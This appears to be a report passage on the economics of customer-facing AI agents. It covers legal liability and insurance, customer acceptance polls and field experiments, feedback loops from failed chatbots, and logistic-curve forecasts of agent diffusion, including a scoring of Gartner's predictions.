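|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for misleading customers | Yes | Yes, because the firm also answers for what its staff say | Only if its output reaches outsiders |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Yes | Probably not | No, if it deals only with software and documents |
| EU product liability | Injury, property and personal data | The same | The same, but not the firm's own losses |
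| Spain's right to a person | Yes | A person is already answering | No |

### Insurers and contracts

Firms can pass some of this risk to an insurer, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) includes insurers among those "sending businesses the bill" for answers that chatbots invent. According to the article, an invented policy is especially risky because it comes through the company's own support channel and so looks as authoritative as a real one.

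Agents' mistakes are hard to insure because many can happen together. If an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because its agent misleads customers, it expects to pay out $1 million a year. If the mistakes are independent, because each comes from an error in that client's own instructions, the chance of five or more claims in a year is about 0.3%. But if all 100 agents run on the same model and the risk is a faulty update that breaks them all, there is a 1% chance a year of a $100 million loss. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve, so it will charge more, cap its payouts or exclude such losses.

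This also affects back-office agents, because they often run on the same models. But a firm can fairly easily describe and limit the risk from a customer-facing agent. For example, an insurer might offer cheap cover for an agent that can refund at most $100 without approval, and refuse to insure one that negotiates prices.

Contracts can also shift the risk. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the customer. A shop could demand that its vendor compensate it for the agent's errors, though a small shop has little power to negotiate. Such a clause would not change what the shop owes its own customers.

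### Does liability slow down customer-facing agents?

The payouts so far are too small to explain much caution. If a claim like Moffatt's costs a firm $1,000, including staff time on the dispute, and the agent saves $2 per request, one successful claim in every 500 requests would cancel the saving. At one in every 10,000 requests, claims would cost only ten cents per request.

A mistake that the agent repeats is more serious. If it gives 5,000 customers the wrong refund rule and a tenth of them lose $650 each by relying on it, the losses total $325,000. If only ten of those 500 customers sue and win, the firm pays $6,500 in damages. The firm bears the rest only if customers can sue together, a regulator orders compensation or the firm decides to repay everyone. Aesthetify's case shows that a consumer association can act even when no customer complains of a loss, although the association in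 that case sought an order to stop, not damages.

Firms are also liable for what their staff tell customers, so replacing an employee with an agent that makes the same number of mistakes adds no new legal duty. But customers can prove an agent's mistakes more easily than those staff make on the phone. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the day of the booking and learned roughly what the reduced fare would be. The tribunal had no evidence of whether the representative said anything about applying after the trip, but it had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A firm could therefore face more successful claims even if its agent is more accurate than its staff.

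Back-office AI creates liability too. An employer that screens applicants with a hiring tool can break discrimination law thousands of times before anyone notices, even though only its own recruiters see the output. A consultancy that delivers a report with invented sources may have to refund the client. These claims can be much larger than a bereavement fare. Liability depends on whether the output harms an outsider, not on which department produced it.

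But many back-office mistakes harm only the firm itself. If an invoice agent pays a supplier twice, nobody sues. To recover its own losses, a company whose coding agent deletes its database would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, because the EU's product liability directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. A firm automating this kind of work therefore has more reason to worry about its own losses than about legal liability.

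Direct evidence about how firms respond to legal risk is scarce. The clearest example is Aesthetify, which switched off its chatbot as soon as it received the warning letter. It then added the filter, which let it run the chatbot without the false claims. Air Canada said it intended to update its chatbot. As far as the rulings show, neither company decided to stop using a chatbot because of its dispute.

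Survey answers are harder to interpret. Data leaks and false statements led firms in Sinch's survey to withdraw agents. Both can cause legal trouble, but a firm might withdraw an agent over them even without legal risk. The two best-known reversals had other causes. Klarna cited quality, and Commonwealth Bank had a dispute with its union over jobs.

Delta launched its customer assistant in October 2025, 20 months after the Moffatt ruling, and later let it cancel trips. Delta has not explained why it limits what the assistant can do, but the reasons may be partly legal. Fully autonomous service was the most common type among the Chinese firms in Roland Berger's study. A Chinese court has refused to enforce a chatbot's promise, but one lower-court ruling is unlikely to have caused this, and Chinese firms differ from European ones in many other ways.

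Spain's law could provide better evidence. From the end of December 2026, researchers could compare firms just above its size thresholds with similar firms just below them, leaving out essential services, which the law covers regardless of size. If the larger firms adopt agents more slowly or rehire service staff and the smaller ones don't, the law would be a plausible cause. But this would measure the effect of a right to speak to a person, not of liability for wrong answers.

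### How clear liability could speed adoption

Legal rules can also make firms more willing to use agents. The preamble to the EU's revised product liability directive says the revision would encourage the uptake of new technologies, including AI, by giving businesses more legal certainty. This is the lawmakers' expectation rather than a finding, but the reasoning is sound in some situations.

A hypothetical retailer could save $1 million a year with a customer-facing agent. Its lawyers cannot tell how a court would treat the agent's mistakes and see a 10% chance of a $15 million judgment, an expected cost of $1.5 million, so the retailer waits. Later rulings establish that firms must compensate misled customers for their actual losses, which the retailer estimates at $200,000 a year. The retailer is now certain to be liable, but it goes ahead because it knows roughly how much it will pay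 and can buy insurance for unusual years.

The effect of these rulings depends on how much liability firms expected beforehand. A retailer that had assumed it would never have to pay would become more cautious. Clear rules can also be expensive to follow. Spain's three-minute target is easy to understand, but it requires firms to keep staff available.

Companies in Canada and Germany can now reasonably expect courts to reject a chatbot's autonomy as an excuse for misinforming customers, and California has ruled out that defence by statute. It is still unclear how much firms could owe, because that depends on whether customers can combine their claims, whether a firm can limit its liability in its terms, and whether a court will enforce an absurdly generous offer. A firm can reduce the last of these risks by having software reject any discount above, say, 20%, whatever the agent has offered.

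## Whether customers accept dealing with an agent

Even if a company has its legal risks under control, customers may refuse to talk to its agent. Most people tell pollsters they would rather deal with a person, but many pick the software when they have a real choice. Their acceptance seems to depend heavily on whether they can still reach a person if the software fails.

### Dislike, doubt and suspicion

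The word "distrust" often covers three different attitudes. Some customers dislike dealing with software even if it solves their problem. Some doubt that it can. Others suspect that the company installed the agent to keep them away from its staff.

These attitudes are easiest to tell apart by what would change the customer's mind. A more capable agent would win over customers who doubt its ability, and a visible button for reaching a person would reassure those who suspect the company of using the agent to keep them away from staff. Neither would do much for customers who simply want to talk to a person. For them, a company can only provide staff or make the agent so much faster that they put up with it. One customer can hold all three attitudes, particularly after a long, frustrating phone call.

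### What people tell pollsters

Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, polled 1,001 American consumers who had recently dealt with customer service. Of these, 53.6% admitted to gaming automated systems to reach a person faster, according to the company's *CX automation has a trust problem* (Krzyzanowski, 2026). *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that 13.6% trusted AI with complex requests and 30.4% had no trust in it at all. But about 85% said they would probably embrace a system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten.

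These answers suggest that customers mostly doubt the agents they have used and would accept better ones, which is also Parloa's sales pitch. The 85% question is easy to agree with because it describes a system that nearly always works, but a real customer can't know in advance that an agent is that reliable.

The research firm Metrigy got a very different impression when it asked consumers to compare an agent with a person. It found that 84.9% preferred a person, and 80.1% still did when assured that either would resolve the issue. Taken literally, the drop means that only about five in every hundred consumers preferred a person because they doubted the agent could resolve the issue. Both polls can be right, since people who prefer a person may still accept an agent when it is more convenient. Neither poll measured how long people would wait for a person.

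AnswerConnect sells call answering by people, so its interest is opposite to Parloa's. In its *AI is transforming the customer experience*, 89% of respondents preferred a real person when contacting a law firm, up from 87% in the previous poll. Yet 71% said resolving the reason for the call mattered most, against 43% for friendliness and 36% for speed.

The strongest independent evidence comes from Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). Consumer Reports is a consumer organization that does not sell AI. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, conducted the survey in September and October 2025 with a nationally representative sample of 4,073 American adults. The survey covers only banks, insurers and other financial companies.

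About 46% of respondents said they had encountered a financial company's customer service chatbot. Of these, 42% felt negative about the experience, 36% felt positive and the rest had no opinion. Among those who had noticed AI in a fraud alert, 70% felt positive about it, so people don't object to every use of AI by their bank. A fraud alert protects the customer's money and doesn't replace a conversation with staff.

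Only 35% were comfortable with a chatbot that could access their account and fix a billing issue. This is a problem for companies because an agent without that access can explain a bill but not correct it. Experience with other AI tools may not make customers much more comfortable. People who had recently used an AI tool were far more comfortable than others with AI driving directions, but not markedly more comfortable with AI in financial matters.

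*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February, shows that people's use of AI is only loosely connected to their opinion of it, though the survey did not cover customer service. It found that 49% used chatbots such as ChatGPT, while only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Adults under 30 were among the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect harm from AI. Among people who never used chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% worries about their personal information and 45% doubts about accuracy.

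### How much people want a person available

The clearest evidence of suspicion comes from a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 business customers and consumers in February and March. Half said that service was easier when companies used generative AI, but 87% said that such companies must offer access to a person. People who refused to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a person if needed might change their minds. These customers may care more about being able to reach a person than about actually talking to one.

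Other polls also suggest that people want a person as a safeguard. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. 81% wanted both, 14% the human alone and 3% the AI alone. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of 2,122 American adults told Johns Hopkins University researchers they wanted a legal right to deal with a person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. The stakes in those settings are usually higher than in company customer service, the subject of the headline.

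Companies have given customers some reason to be suspicious. Isabelle Zdatny argues in Qualtrics' report *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* that too many companies use AI to cut costs and that customers can tell. The title makes the failures sound worse than they are. According to Entrepreneur, nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, so about four in five saw some.

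### What people do when they can choose

In a separate release, Gartner (2026) reports that 49% of customers would have been willing to use a chatbot for their most recent service contact if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used one. Its analyst Eric Keller blames bad past experiences. Judging by the wording of the question, another cause may be that some of these customers were dealing with companies that had no chatbot. At Air India, where every customer can use one, about half try it first.

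*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made the hiring decisions. Professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to go worse, but applicants interviewed by the AI agent were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. According to Chicago Booth, they were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be working there after 30 days.

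About 80% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. The researchers suggest that applicants found it fairer, more standardized, or more convenient because it was always available. Seeming human was not the reason they picked it. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that applicants rated it significantly less natural than a recruiter, and that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews.

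Applicants had little reason to suspect that the agent was there to obstruct them, because a person would judge their interview whichever option they chose. The agent only had to ask questions and listen. A customer disputing a bill needs the agent to understand an unusual problem and do something about it, and may believe that a person would be more generous. The experiment shows that dislike of talking to software is weaker than polls suggest, at least when doing so saves time, but it is weaker evidence of whether customers would trust an agent with a complaint.

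### Knowing that it is AI

In a 2019 field experiment on sales calls, Xueming Luo and co-authors found that customers bought far less when told at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot. Companies could see this as a reason not to disclose their agents, but EU law now requires them to.

The effect may be smaller today in written chats, because people usually know what they are talking to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. One group saw a label identifying it as AI, another saw a notice that it intended to persuade them, and a control group of 509 saw neither. In the control group, 98% recognized that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

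The notice about intent made the chatbot less persuasive. People might not have guessed that intent, whereas the AI label mostly confirmed what they could already see. A phone company's agent might therefore lose little by disclosing that it is software, but much more by disclosing that its job is to stop customers from cancelling. But people were typing in this experiment, and a realistic voice on the phone is harder to recognize as AI, so the 2019 result may still hold for calls.

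### Satisfaction when the agent succeeds

Alibaba's 2024 trial of a customer-facing agent is the best evidence that customers can be unhappy with an agent even when it solves their problems. When the agent finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to contact Alibaba again about the same problem than similar customers who had dealt with staff, but their ratings were 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues think the gap comes from how the agent communicated, since it seems to have resolved issues about as well as staff did.

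Ratings fell by 0.41 points across all the chats that qualified for the agent. Weighted by the size of each group, chats the agent completed accounted for roughly two-thirds of the fall, and chats that staff had to take over accounted for the rest. A company that improved only its agent's success rate could therefore see its ratings drop further.

Some of the customers who didn't come back may have given up rather than stayed away out of dislike. Customers rated only 17% of chats in the trial, and agents have become better at conversation since 2024.

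When the agent met a request beyond its abilities and a person took over, customers rated the chat about the same as one handled entirely by staff. These handovers usually came early, before customers were very annoyed. Frustrated customers tended to reach a person late, and their ratings fell by almost a full point. When supervisors took over on their own initiative, ratings fell by 0.52 points.

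A separate field experiment also found that an earlier failure is hard to repair. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long trial of AI assistance with 138 service staff and more than 250,000 conversations. According to Wang and colleagues, the assistance led to faster replies and happier customers in some chats, but performed poorly when staff had to recover from a previous service failure.

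### How bad bots hurt better ones

Only 27% of the customers in Gartner's survey said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A simple model shows how quickly this can empty an agent's queue. Suppose that every unresolved request counts as a bad experience, and that customers who give up on the agent never return to it. If the agent resolves a share R of the requests it attempts, the share of its users who remain willing after one contact is

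R + 0.27 × (1 − R)

An agent that resolves 40% keeps 56% of its users after one contact each. The table shows what happens over further contacts.

| Contacts per customer | Agent resolves 40% | Agent resolves 70% | Agent resolves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% still willing | 78% | 93% |
| 3 | 18% | 48% | 80% |
| 5 | 6% | 29% | 68% |

Suppose a company replaces an agent that resolves 40% of the requests it attempts with one that resolves 80%, but by then 60% of customers have learned to ask for a person at once. Of 1,000 contacts, 600 go straight to staff, and the new agent resolves 320 of the other 400, or 32% of all contacts. The old agent resolved 400 of 1,000 when every customer still tried it. A manager who looks only at the share of all contacts resolved might cancel the new agent, even though it is twice as likely to resolve a request it attempts.

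Counting only the 400 requests that the agent attempted would give 80%, but, as at Air India, this would overstate how well the agent performs if the customers who avoid it have harder problems.

The model overstates the damage because people who tell a pollster they would never use a chatbot again may still use one at midnight, when the staff have gone home. It also understates the damage because customers carry their expectations from one company to the next. In Parloa's poll, 85.4% said they forgave service staff for making them repeat themselves because they had expected the automated system to fail anyway. Even a bank with an excellent agent is therefore hurt by the bad bots its customers have used elsewhere, and it has no way to recover what it loses.

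Actual use is consistent with this feedback loop. Gartner (2026) found no statistically significant change in the use of company chatbots since 2022, even though the underlying models are much better. Service leaders put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, but only 24% could show positive financial returns from it, and Gartner suggests that low use helps explain why. Use could also have stayed flat because companies hide their chatbots or customers have switched to other AI tools. Airbnb's rising share of issues resolved without staff shows that a company can escape the loop.

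Keller advises companies to start with the kinds of requests their agent has proved able to resolve, tell customers what it can do, and widen its scope later. An agent that attempts 300 of every 1,000 requests and resolves 90% of them handles 270. That is fewer than the 400 that the 40% agent handled at first, but it disappoints 30 customers instead of 600. The company gives up some savings at the start to keep customers willing to use the agent, which is one reason a careful rollout looks slow in adoption and substitution figures.

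Seeing an agent succeed may also help customers accept one. In Intercom's *Announcing ‘The 2026 AI Sentiment Report’* (2026), 49% of people said their overall experience with AI was positive, and 74% felt positive after watching a short video of an agent resolving a real customer's query. Intercom developed the Fin agent and chose a video in which the agent succeeded. The result shows that opinions can shift within minutes, but not that people would use an agent more often.

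### Why employees are different

An employer can require its staff to use a tool, train them and make sure that their pay doesn't suffer. In the Alibaba trial, staff earned the same for a chat that qualified for the agent whether they or the agent finished it. The day after the trial ended, Alibaba gave the agent to all of the workers. But a company that requires its customers to deal with an agent risks losing them.

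Employees also get more practice with an agent than customers do. Each of the 302 staff with the agent supervised about 37 of its chats in 17 days, which was enough to notice which requests it handled badly. A customer who contacts a shop three times a year would need about 12 years to have that many chats, and would see only their own problems. Employees can also correct the mistakes they find, whereas customers usually have to persuade someone else to do it.

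But staff don't always accept the tools their employer buys. Alibaba's new hires ignored their assistant's suggestions in about four-fifths of the chats that Ni and colleagues studied. In the interview experiment, recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as from human ones, so they spent some of the time that applicants saved. Commonwealth Bank's staff went to a tribunal through their union when the bank linked a bot to job cuts.

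A tool that helps with part of a job can make the rest feel worse. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied a meal delivery company that introduced AI for its customer service chats. Staff who worked only on chats felt better, especially new staff and weaker performers, but those who also worked on other channels felt worse. The researchers attribute this to a change in what staff compared their work with. For example, someone who gets help with every chat in the morning may find unaided phone calls harder to bear in the afternoon.

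Employees' resistance to AI agents is less visible than customers'. Adoption surveys may understate resistance in the back office, because a department counts as having adopted AI even if a finance clerk retypes everything its invoice agent produces. In customer service, a caller who demands a human appears in the escalation figures the same day, and resistance also shows up in containment and resolution rates.

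### Customers who bring their own AI

Many customers who avoid company chatbots use AI anyway. Gartner found that customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini in their latest service contact as the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year. By November, more than half of consumers were using AI to help with customer service queries, according to the interview *Q&A* (Sandle, 2026).

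These customers are evidently willing to deal with software. They may trust an outside tool more because they chose it and because it doesn't work for the company they are arguing with. Suspicion would explain this better than dislike or doubt.

Outside tools can answer general questions, such as how to restart a router, without the customer contacting the company. Customers still have to contact the company to make a transaction, get information from their account or get help with a complex problem. AI also makes complaints easier to write, so people who would once have given up may now send one.

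Customers' own AI assistants can reduce the number of contacts a company receives while increasing its work. Suppose 1,000 customers have a problem. Half need information, and 400 of them contact the company. The other half need the company to do something, but only 300 of them make the effort to ask. If the customers use their own AI assistants, 300 of the 400 get their information elsewhere, while 450 of the 500 who need action ask for it. Contacts fall by 21%, from 700 to 550. But if staff spend four minutes on each request for information and twelve on each request for action, their work rises by about 12%, from 5,200 minutes to 5,800. The company's agent also loses most of the easy questions, which it handled best.

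The extra 150 requests cost the company money, but the customers making them may be getting refunds they were always owed. A company that had relied on customers giving up on their claims would lose the most.

Gartner found that 58% of customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task for them, but people are more cautious about letting it handle money on its own. In Consumer Reports' survey, 32% were comfortable with an AI agent that moved money between their accounts to avoid fees without asking each time. Only 1% said they had used a financial service where AI acted without preset rules, and most of those described ordinary automation such as overdraft protection. The most popular safeguard, chosen by 47%, was being able to speak with a person at any time to override or stop the agent.

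A customer's agent can wait on hold and repeat itself, which spares the customer much of the trouble of calling but creates new problems for companies. Parloa's *Where Have All the Hotlines Gone?* reports that older phone systems can't process spoken requests from AI callers, and that identity checks designed for people fail when the caller is software. Parloa sells newer systems, but the identity problem affects any company, since a fraudster's agent can claim to act for a customer as easily as the customer's own can. Software can also keep retrying a trick that rarely works until it succeeds.

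Some customers' agents will ask for a person because their owners would have. A company that guarantees access to a person, as Klarna promises and Spanish law requires of many firms, could end up paying staff to talk to customers' agents. It could avoid some of this by letting customers authorize their agents in its app and sending those agents' routine requests directly to its own systems.

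## What this implies for forecasts of agent diffusion

Some obstacles to customer-facing agents limit how far the agents can ever spread, some slow their spread, and others only delay its start. Confusing these effects can make a ten-year forecast badly wrong even if the one-year forecast is accurate.

### The logistic curve

Forecasters often model the spread of a technology with the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

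A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is adoption at time t, such as the share of firms with an agent or the share of contacts that agents resolve. K is the ceiling, r is the speed of adoption, and t0 is the midpoint, when A reaches half of K. The constant e is about 2.718.

The S-shape comes from assuming that firms copy one another, so growth depends on both how many firms already have the technology and how many have yet to adopt it. With a ceiling of 100% and r = 1 per year, adoption grows at a rate of nine percentage points a year when it is at 10%, 25 points at 50%, and nine again at 90%.

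A lasting right to reach a person lowers the ceiling K. If agents could resolve 80% of contacts but a fifth of customers always insisted on a person, agents would resolve at most 64%, however good the rollout. Customers who refuse to use agents lower K in the same way, even without a law. Salesforce reports that 77% of companies with customer-facing AI let customers ask for a person at any point, so many firms also accept a lower ceiling by choice.

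Slow learning and integration lower r. In the same survey, 59% of service leaders called data readiness a major obstacle to AI, and 70% of respondents said privacy concerns delayed or limited their rollouts. Firms can eventually fix most of these problems, so they affect the speed of adoption more than its ceiling.

A reliability threshold delays t0. In the earlier example with invented costs, an unchecked agent paid for itself only if it got at most 5% of cases wrong, while reviewed work could tolerate about 26%. Suppose agents get 20% wrong today and that error rate halves every 18 months. Firms can automate reviewed work now but must wait three years before unchecked agents pay for themselves. If both then spread with r = 1, unchecked work is at only 5% when reviewed work reaches 50%. Six years later, the gap has shrunk from 45 points to under five without any special effort to close it.

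### Why early data do not show the ceiling

The table compares two hypothetical technologies. Both reach 5% of firms in the first survey and 8% a year later, but one will eventually reach every firm and the other will stop at 30%.

| Year | K = 100%, r = 0.50 | K = 30%, r = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 39% | 24% |
| 10 | 89% | 30% |

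After two years the curves differ by 0.6 percentage points. A survey would need about 11,000 respondents for a margin of error that small, and Gartner's surveys of service leaders have around 300. A survey of 300 couldn't distinguish the curves with confidence until about the fourth year. Until then, it couldn't reliably show whether a technology was spreading quickly towards a low ceiling or slowly towards a high one.

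Forecasters also cannot tell from early data whether adoption is low because the ceiling (K) is low or because the midpoint (t0) is late. While adoption (A) is small, the curve is almost exactly K × e^(−r × t0) × e^(rt), so they can estimate the growth rate r and the product K × e^(−r × t0), but not K or t0 separately. With r = 0.5 per year, halving the ceiling and moving the midpoint 1.4 years earlier leaves the first few years of the curve nearly unchanged.

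### Fast adoption, few new staff cuts

If the ceiling is 100%, the formula rearranges to

ln(A / (1 − A)) = r(t − t0)

The left side is called the log-odds of A. It rises by r every year, so two surveys are enough for a rough estimate of the speed.

Salesforce's figure for agent adoption in service organizations rose from 39% in April and May 2025 to 66% about a year later, a gain of 1.11 in log-odds. The share of service leaders who had cut staff because of AI was 20% in October 2025, according to Gartner, and 21% in July and August 2026, according to Gibson, a gain of 0.06 in log-odds over about ten months. If both log-odds kept rising at these rates, 90% of service organizations would have agents by the summer of 2027, but the share of leaders who had cut staff because of AI would not reach 50% until about 2044.

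The second date is nearly meaningless, because a gain of 0.06 is well within sampling error. With 321 leaders in the first survey and 275 in the second, the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.34 to a rise of 0.46. At the top of that range, half of the organizations would have cut staff by the end of 2028. Even then, staff cuts would be spreading less than half as fast as adoption in Salesforce's figure.

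The gain also depends on the assumption that every firm could eventually cut staff. If only a quarter of firms ever would, the right measure is ln(A / (0.25 − A)). It rose by 0.27, more than four times the gain under the original assumption, and the process would already be 84% complete. The two survey results are therefore consistent with a process that is either at an early stage or nearly over.

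The two pairs of surveys also differ in ways unrelated to diffusion. Salesforce sells AI agents, and only 41% of its respondents were service leaders. The rest were front-line staff or operations specialists, while Gartner surveyed only leaders. The logistic curve may also fit staff cuts poorly, because it never falls and firms can rehire.

Autonomy seems to be growing more slowly than adoption but faster than staff cuts, though the evidence comes from a single company. Airbnb's share of issues resolved without staff rose from about a third in the last quarter of 2025 to 45% by August 2026, a gain of about 0.5 in log-odds over nine months. Airbnb is probably ahead of most companies. Salesforce's survey, which covers thousands of organizations, found that AI completed 40% of AI-assisted resolutions alone, but it has no earlier figure for comparison.

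### How Gartner's forecasts have done

Gartner has published many forecasts with specific dates about AI in customer service. They are useful for checking how well experts predict diffusion, though several can't be scored because there is no agreed way to measure the outcome.

In August 2022, Gartner (2022) predicted that conversational AI would cut contact centres' labour costs by $80 billion in 2026. It expected AI to automate 10% of interactions by then, up from an estimated 1.6%. It also estimated that contact centres employed about 17 million people worldwide.

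Gartner's forecast of $80 billion in savings was probably much too high. If automating a tenth of interactions saved a tenth of labour costs, those costs would have to total $800 billion, or $47,000 per employee, which is a lot for a workforce with many people in low-wage countries. Gartner also counted partial automation, such as software that collects a caller's name and policy number. It thought this could shorten a call by up to a third.

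The cuts that leaders reported in 2026 came to about 3.5% of service staff over 18 months. Cutting 3.5% of a workforce of 17 million people at $47,000 each would save about $28 billion a year. Hiring that firms avoided and cuts made before 2025 would add to this, but together they would have to save almost twice as much as the reported cuts to bring the total to $80 billion.

The forecast of one in ten interactions looks closer. Gartner's own survey found that 7% of customers had used a company's chatbot in their most recent service contact. Some of those chats failed, but automated phone calls would add to the total, so the true share could be above or below 10%.

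Gartner made this forecast three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models then improved greatly, yet the share of automated contacts seems to have ended up near the forecast. One explanation is that the models were not the main constraint. Gartner had expected adoption to be slow because of the cost of specialists and integration, which it put at $1,000 to $1,500 for each employee's workstation. A centre with 2,500 staff would have paid at least $2.5 million before automating any calls.

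A second forecast, from Gartner (2025), is that agents will resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a person by 2029, cutting operating costs by 30%. The savings depend heavily on which issues count as common. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 650 were short and took up 38% of staff time. If those are the common ones, resolving 80% of them would save 31% of staff time, close to the 30% cut in operating costs that Gartner forecasts.

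But that assumes the agent is free. At $0.99 per resolution, the 520 resolved requests would cost $515 and save $1,560 of domestic staff time at $36 an hour, a net saving of about 20% of the wage bill. With outsourced staff at $12 an hour, the net saving would be almost nothing. Gartner itself expects the cost per resolution to exceed $3 by 2030, and at $3 the agent would cost as much as the domestic staff time it saves.

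Agents could therefore resolve 80% of common issues without delivering most of the promised saving. Consistent with this, Gartner predicted in March 2026 that more than half of service organizations would double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent reduction in staff. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the 275 leaders in Gartner's summer survey had achieved the return they expected from AI. This shows disappointment more than failure, since a firm that hoped to save 30% and saved 20% would be among the other 96%.

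### Will firms rehire the staff they cut?

In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire by 2027, for similar work under different job titles. Six months later, 7% of leaders said they had rehired after earlier reductions, and another 11% planned to within 18 months. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross called these results early signs supporting the prediction.

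The 7% who had rehired are a share of all the leaders surveyed, while the prediction covers only companies that cut staff because of AI, which were 21% of the sample. If every leader who had rehired came from that group, a third of the group had rehired (7 divided by 21). Adding planned rehiring would bring the share to 86%. But the question about rehiring covered all earlier reductions, including those unrelated to AI. If only half of the rehiring followed AI-related cuts, the shares would fall to 17% and 43%.

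The published figures are therefore not enough to tell whether the forecast is on course. Some of the planned rehiring could also happen too late for the forecast, because 18 months from the survey runs into early 2028. A company that creates a job such as "AI conversation specialist" may not report it to a pollster as rehiring.

A newer forecast counts employees rather than companies. Gartner (2026) predicted in October that 30% of employees whom companies dismissed and replaced with AI, across all kinds of work, would be rehired by 2029. A company that dismisses 100 people and takes back five counts as a company that rehired, but only 5% of its dismissed employees return. If all companies cut the same number of people and half of the companies rehired, those companies would have to take back 60% of the people they dismissed to reach 30% overall. Readers who treat the two forecasts as the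 same number will expect far more returning staff than either implies.

In a related June forecast, Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organizations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would drop those plans by 2027. Roland Berger's surveys offer some support, since the share of firms planning almost complete automation roughly halved, but firms can be interested in automation without planning to cut staff.

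Gartner (2025) predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. This is almost certain to come true, but it is little help in predicting how far agents will spread, because it would still be correct if every one of those companies replaced 95% of its service staff.

### How fast agents spread when little stands in their way

OpenAI's employees show how quickly agents can spread in a company with few obstacles. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, with use of ChatGPT among OpenAI's staff, users at other organizations, and individuals with personal accounts. OpenAI employs several of the researchers and paid two others to work on the study as contractors.

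In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens (the small units of text that a model writes) that OpenAI's staff generated with the two products. The share was 63.3% at other organizations and 16.5% for individuals.

Agents' share of tokens overstates how many people use them, because an agent working on a task for an hour writes far more than a chatbot answering a question. Only 17.3% of users at outside organizations, and fewer than 1% of individual users, used Codex during the period. A small group of heavy users accounts for much of the total. Codex wrote 88.3% of all tokens generated by engineers at outside organizations, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

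Growth from that low base has been fast. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reports that the share of users at outside organizations who used Codex was barely above zero in August 2025.

Codex use spread quickly inside OpenAI, even in departments that started late. Legal and recruiting staff hardly used it in January 2026. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of output tokens in such departments, and within a month it produced about 75%. That is a log-odds gain of 2.5 in one month, more than twice the gain in Salesforce's adoption figure over a year. OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting feedback from staff at the time, and Codex was improving.

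Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined adoption, usage would be similar wherever the same model was available. They attribute the differences to workers' skills, managers' expectations, access to files and systems, and procedures for reviewing output. But OpenAI's staff also have no limits on their usage, and much of their work is close to the product. Outside firms may use Codex less because they have less work for which it is worth the price.

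The same data show a widening gap between outside firms. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the 10% of business customers with the most output tokens per user with those in the middle of the ranking. In January 2026 the top group generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle group, and by June 8.3 times as many, though both had access to the same models. OpenAI selects the top group each month by tokens per user, the same measure it then compares, so a few very heavy users can widen the gap. Even so, an average r for all firms would hide large differences.

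Codex is a benchmark for internal work only. An employer can train its lawyers and give them access to its files, but it cannot require its customers to attend training. The study shows that r can be very high for employees when managers push, but it does not estimate K or r for customers. It also does not measure staff savings. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but this does not mean that the company needed only one-thirteenth as many lawyers.

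### Capability or organizational change

Forecasters disagree about whether better models or slower changes inside organizations will determine the pace of diffusion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organizational change than by progress in capabilities. They contrast this position with "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will overcome such bottlenecks. They say many chief executives of AI companies hold that view.

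Narayanan and Kapoor made the underlying argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. They argue that diffusion in safety-critical uses lags decades behind invention. Most customer service is not safety-critical, so their argument implies a shorter delay for a refund agent than for software that prescribes medicine.

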